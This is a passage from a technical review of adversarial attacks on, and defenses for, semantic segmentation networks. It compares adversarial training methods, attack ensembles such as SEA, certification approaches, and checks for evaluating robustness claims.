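The three-step attacks in these experiments used a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.03. When an attack starts from the original image, a pixel value therefore reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at all three steps. Under plain cross-entropy, much of the gradient also comes from pixels that the attack has already flipped to a wrong class. The attacks used in training probably leave many pixels correctly classified that a longer attack would flip, so the model never learns to resist the perturbations that later defeat it.

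Training can lower the loss on such images by making the predictions stable throughout the perturbation budget, or by changing the loss surface so that three steps of PGD miss perturbations that would still cause errors. The second outcome is gradient masking, which random fields can also produce, and the training loss alone doesn't distinguish it from real robustness.

Croce and colleagues varied the number of attack steps and the length of training for a UPerNet on Pascal VOC. They trained only on attacked images, with a budget of 4/255. The table gives pixel accuracy under their ensemble. A "robust" backbone comes from a classifier already adversarially trained on ImageNet.

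| Initial backbone | Attack steps in training | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Normal | 2 | 300 | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% | 4.6% |
| Normal | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% | 22.0% |
| Normal | 5 | 300 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% | 23.7% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% | 9.3% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% |

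Fifty epochs of training with a two-step attack are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust. The same training gave this segmentation network the best clean accuracy in the table but almost no robustness. Training longer with the two-step attack provided much of the missing robustness at 4/255, so training with a weak attack doesn't always fail completely. At 8/255, however, the models trained with a five-step attack were far more robust.

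Clean images in the training batch may be another cause. Halmosi and Jelasity trained a PSPNet on the same three-step attack without any clean images. Under 120 steps of PGD, it scored slightly worse than the version trained on half-clean batches, with 11.3% mIoU against 14.7%. When they took the worst of several attacks for each image, their model scored 10.1% and the half-clean version 0.7%. They hypothesize that half-clean batches distort the gradient in a way that disrupts PGD in particular. Their model came from epoch 487 of training, so the length of training may account for some of the difference. It also scored much lower on clean images, with 42.5% against 69.0%.

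### Why one-step training fails

For classifiers, researchers have found ways to train on single-step attacks, which require far less computation. Plain FGSM training fails even for classifiers because the model becomes robust only to single-step attacks, and it sometimes scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones. This second problem, called label leaking, arises because FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label in such a simple way that the network can learn to recognize the label from the perturbation. Improved single-step methods avoid both problems in classification.

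Gu and colleagues argue that these methods don't carry over to segmentation because one step doesn't flip enough pixels, so a training image made in one step is a poor substitute for the worst case. The failure of two-step training in the table above supports this argument.

SegPGD was designed to attack more effectively than PGD in the same few steps. In the half-clean models of Gu and colleagues, training on SegPGD instead of PGD raised mIoU under a 100-step attack by nine points for three-step training on Cityscapes, and by 0.3 to 2.3 points in the other three cases. Increasing the number of attack steps in training from three to seven usually helped more than switching to SegPGD.

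### An ensemble for testing

The standard test for robust classifiers, AutoAttack, runs several attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) by Croce and colleagues applies the same idea to segmentation. It attacks each image three times, using masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and the Jensen-Shannon divergence as the losses. Each run takes 300 iterations of AutoPGD, so each image requires 900 gradient steps.

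For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging result for each image:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{SEA} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\ \min_{j}\ \mathrm{Acc}\big(x_i+\delta_i^{(j)}\big),$$

where $\delta_i^{(j)}$ is the perturbation from attack $j$ on image $i$. Suppose one attack leaves two images with 80% and 20% accuracy, and another leaves them with 30% and 70%. Each attack averages 50%, but the minimum for each image gives an average of 25%. For mIoU, SEA uses the greedy search over images instead.

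Each run uses the shrinking budget, which starts at twice the permitted size. Croce and colleagues introduced it because attacks at a constant budget sometimes got stuck regardless of the loss function. Accuracy eventually fell to zero at larger budgets, so the gradients were informative and the attack only needed a better starting point.

On the Pascal VOC model in the last row of the table, attacks with the three losses reduced pixel accuracy to 74.0%, 77.5% and 73.9% at 8/255, and the ensemble reduced it to 71.7%. The class-balanced loss was the weakest of the three by this measure, but removing it from the ensemble raised accuracy to 72.2%. Extending each run from 300 to 500 iterations lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points, and repeating the test with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

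Unlike AutoAttack, SEA has no black-box attack, so Croce and colleagues warn that it can overestimate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients. They consider masking unusual after adversarial training. The DDC-AT results suggest that it does happen, although SEA still broke the DDC-AT model.

At 12/255, perturbations computed on a normally trained Segmenter reduced the accuracy of a robust Segmenter for ADE20K only from 69.1% to 68.3%. Perturbations from another adversarially trained model reduced it to 57.4%, and SEA, with access to the weights, reduced it to 8.9%. If gradient masking had protected the robust model, the transferred perturbations might have done more damage than the direct attack. The results also show that withstanding transferred perturbations alone is weak evidence of robustness.

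### Robustness inherited from ImageNet

Segmentation networks normally start from a backbone trained to classify ImageNet images, which has no adversarial robustness. The ConvNeXt-T classifier that Croce and colleagues used had 0.0% accuracy under attack with perturbations of up to 4/255, against 49.5% for an adversarially trained version. Their method, PIR-AT, uses the robust version as the starting backbone. The decoder starts with random weights as usual, and the whole network is then adversarially trained on segmentation.

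This change made a large difference when training was short, raising accuracy at 4/255 from 2.6% to 86.7% with two attack steps and 50 epochs. That result was slightly better than 300 epochs from a normal backbone, the basis for the claim of up to six times less training. On ADE20K, 32 epochs from a robust backbone gave higher accuracy under attack than 128 epochs from a normal one. These comparisons leave out the compute used to train the robust classifier, but anyone can download one already trained.

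With five steps, PIR-AT kept 71.7% accuracy at 8/255 after 50 epochs, and the model with a normal backbone kept 71.5% after 300. Starting from a robust backbone therefore seems mainly to save training time at this perturbation size. At 12/255, PIR-AT still led by about four points.

PIR-AT also worked on the older PSPNet design. On Pascal VOC, a PSPNet trained with PIR-AT kept 50.6% at 8/255, while one trained with DDC-AT kept 0%. The two methods differ in more than their starting point, since DDC-AT used three attack steps and batches in which half the images were clean. Still, the comparison rules out the PSPNet design as the reason for DDC-AT's collapse.

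The losses from SEA are better than cross-entropy for attacks, but Croce and colleagues saw no improvement when they used them in training. They had expected this because training, unlike an attack, has to concentrate on the worst errors.

Later attacks have barely lowered the 71.7%. The combination of several Tsallis losses by Matyasko and colleagues left 71.2% on this model in 2026.

### Trying harder

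Halmosi and colleagues ran a broader retest in 2024, using ten attacks on 22 adversarially trained models at 8/255. The attacks included four losses from an earlier version of SEA, ALMA prox, DAG with two step sizes, and two of their own that use the Adam optimizer. They kept the worst result for each image.

No model trained on half-clean batches kept a pixel accuracy above 0.51%. These models included DDC-AT and new SegPGD models, which Halmosi and colleagues trained with the published code because the original weights weren't available. They copied the configuration of the three-step PGD models, so the result may not apply to the seven-step SegPGD models that did best in Gu and colleagues' tests.

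A defended model could look almost fully robust under one attack and fail under another. A DeepLabV3 trained with DDC-AT had an image-wise mIoU of 49.6% on clean Cityscapes images. DAG with the smaller step size, clipped to the budget, reduced this to 45.3%, and with the larger step size to 20.8%. Plain cross-entropy with 200 steps of Adam reduced it to 1.1%.

Models trained only on attacked images kept some accuracy, and among these the choice of training attack mattered more. On Cityscapes, a PSPNet trained on SegPGD kept 69.8% of pixels correct, compared with 51.5% for one trained on PGD. The corresponding Pascal VOC models were poor even without an attack. Their accuracy was then about 79%, only five points more than labeling every pixel as background would give.

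The retest found nearly the same pixel accuracy for PIR-AT as Croce and colleagues did. The version with the larger ConvNeXt-S backbone kept 70.6% under the retest's ten attacks and 71.0% under SEA, although the two groups cropped and resized the images differently. The two results aren't fully independent, because the most effective of the ten attacks on these models used the SEA losses.

Halmosi and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from the same models, because the attacks mostly damage predictions on objects. Excluding background pixels lowers the 70.6% to 55.5%, compared with 88.5% on clean foreground. The image-wise mIoU is lower still, because small objects tend to disappear from the predictions. PIR-AT does improve on DDC-AT, but it isn't reliable for finding small objects under attack.

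### EroSeg-AT

In January 2026, Song and colleagues introduced EroSeg-AT, which uses their erosion attack for training. They trained PSPNet and DeepLabV3 with three or seven attack steps and compared EroSeg-AT with training on PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and the RP-PGD attack by Zhang and colleagues. EroSeg-AT had the highest mIoU in every test under attack.

The tests were weak, however. Song and colleagues used PGD with 10 and 20 steps and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), an older method for attacking classifiers. They used neither SEA nor any other ensemble, and they didn't report results under EroSeg, which their paper shows to be much stronger than PGD on undefended models.

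The seven-step models lost 8 to 13 points when PGD went from 10 steps to 20, so their scores were still falling fast when the test stopped. At 20 steps, EroSeg-AT led RP-PGD training by only 0.5 to 1.8 points. DDC-AT had a larger lead than that at 10 steps and had lost it by 100 steps.

Song and colleagues also list $\alpha$, the usual symbol for the step size, as 0.001. If the PGD tests used this value, 20 steps could move a pixel value at most 0.02 from its starting point, less than the budget of 0.031. The training objective combines the losses on clean and attacked images, as in the models that later collapsed. The published scores therefore can't establish whether EroSeg-AT is robust.

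### Guarantees for many pixels at once

A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's worst-case accuracy under perturbations of a given size, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

Randomized smoothing obtains certificates by running the network on many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$, and letting the copies vote. If a class wins with probability $p$ under the noise, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

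$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a guarantee against length 0.1 needs a class that wins at least 69% of the time. In segmentation, each pixel holds its own vote.

A finite number of copies gives only an estimate of $p$, so every guarantee has a small chance of being false. If that chance is 0.1% per pixel, an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels could have about a thousand false guarantees. The simplest way to keep the chance of any false guarantee in the image at 0.1% is to divide that risk among the pixels, which leaves about one in a billion for each. A pixel with a unanimous vote then needs 57 copies instead of 19, and a pixel with a few dissenting votes needs more.

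SegCertify, a 2021 method by Marc Fischer, Baader and Vechev, divides the risk more efficiently and abstains at doubtful pixels. In December 2025, Massena and colleagues compared it with a faster approach that uses a DeepLabV3 with layers that limit how fast its output can change. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ therefore changes the whole array of scores by at most $L\epsilon$, where $L$ is a known constant.

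Flipping pixel $i$ requires closing the gap $M_i$ between its two highest scores. The cheapest way is to lower the top score by $M_i/2$ and raise the other by $M_i/2$, a change of length $M_i/\sqrt{2}$. The pixel is therefore safe from any perturbation shorter than $R_i = M_i/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$. Changes at different pixels add up as squares, so the number of correct pixels that one perturbation can flip is at most the largest $n$ for which

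$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_{(k)}^2 \le \epsilon^2,$$

with the pixels in order from the smallest $R$ to the largest. Take four pixels with radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09 and a perturbation of length 0.1. Separately, none of the four has a guarantee. But the first two squares add up to 0.0061 and the first three to 0.0125, which is over the limit of 0.01, so no single perturbation can flip more than two of them. The calculation involves no sampling and takes one pass through the network plus a sort.

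The table compares the guaranteed pixel accuracy on Cityscapes. It counts abstentions as errors.

| Length of perturbation | Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Limited network, one pass | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, 60 copies | 53.5% | 60 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, 80 copies | 83.1% | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Limited network, one pass | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, 60 copies | 38.9% | 60 s |
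| 0.17 | SegCertify, 120 copies | 84.8% | 63 s |

SegCertify does poorly with 60 copies, probably because it then needs stronger noise to prove the same radius, and the network segments noisier images less accurately. With enough copies it beats the limited network, but it takes about 600 times as long to run, so Massena and colleagues ran it on only 100 images.

Both lengths in the table are hundreds of times smaller than the length of a full 8/255 perturbation, so these certificates can't show whether a model such as PIR-AT is robust at 8/255.

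The guarantees can also be too loose to use. On endoscopy images of polyps, the limited network could miss up to 61% of the polyp pixels under a perturbation of length 0.1, and up to 87% at 0.3, including those it misses without any perturbation. The true worst case may be milder, because the calculation covers every output change within the limit, whether or not an image perturbation can produce it. The approach also does not yet work for standard transformers, because ordinary attention layers have no such limit on how fast their output changes.

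### Checking a robustness claim

These checks apply to a paper that reports a robust segmentation model, or to a tester's own results:

- Plot the score against the number of attack steps and continue until it levels off. DDC-AT fell from 28.5% to 10.5% between 10 steps and 100.
- Don't accept a plateau under one attack. PGD seemed to level off at around 14% on the Cityscapes version of DDC-AT, and CIRA+ then reduced it to 0.5%.
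- Use several losses, keep the worst result for each image and include the strongest attack available. The EroSeg-AT paper introduced a strong attack and left it out of the tests of its own defence.
- Make sure that the step size and number of steps allow the attack to use the whole budget. Twenty steps of 0.001 can't do so at 8/255.
- Test small budgets as well as 8/255, and raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. DDC-AT had already failed at 2/255. If a model keeps its accuracy even under enormous perturbations, the attack is probably at fault.
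- Look at how the model was trained. Half-clean batches and two- or three-step attacks preceded most of the collapses, usually in models with nearly normal clean accuracy. PIR-AT shows that high clean accuracy isn't proof of a problem.
- Give little credit for surviving perturbations from another model. The robust Segmenter kept 68.3% under one such test and 8.9% under a direct attack.
- Ask for foreground accuracy and image-wise mIoU. PIR-AT's 70.6% of pixels became 55.5% without the background.
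- Check that the weights are public. Other researchers could retest DDC-AT and PIR-AT directly, but they had to retrain the SegPGD models.
- For a certificate, convert the guaranteed size into the units of the attack. A length of 0.1 sounds larger than 8/255 and is hundreds of times smaller on a full image.
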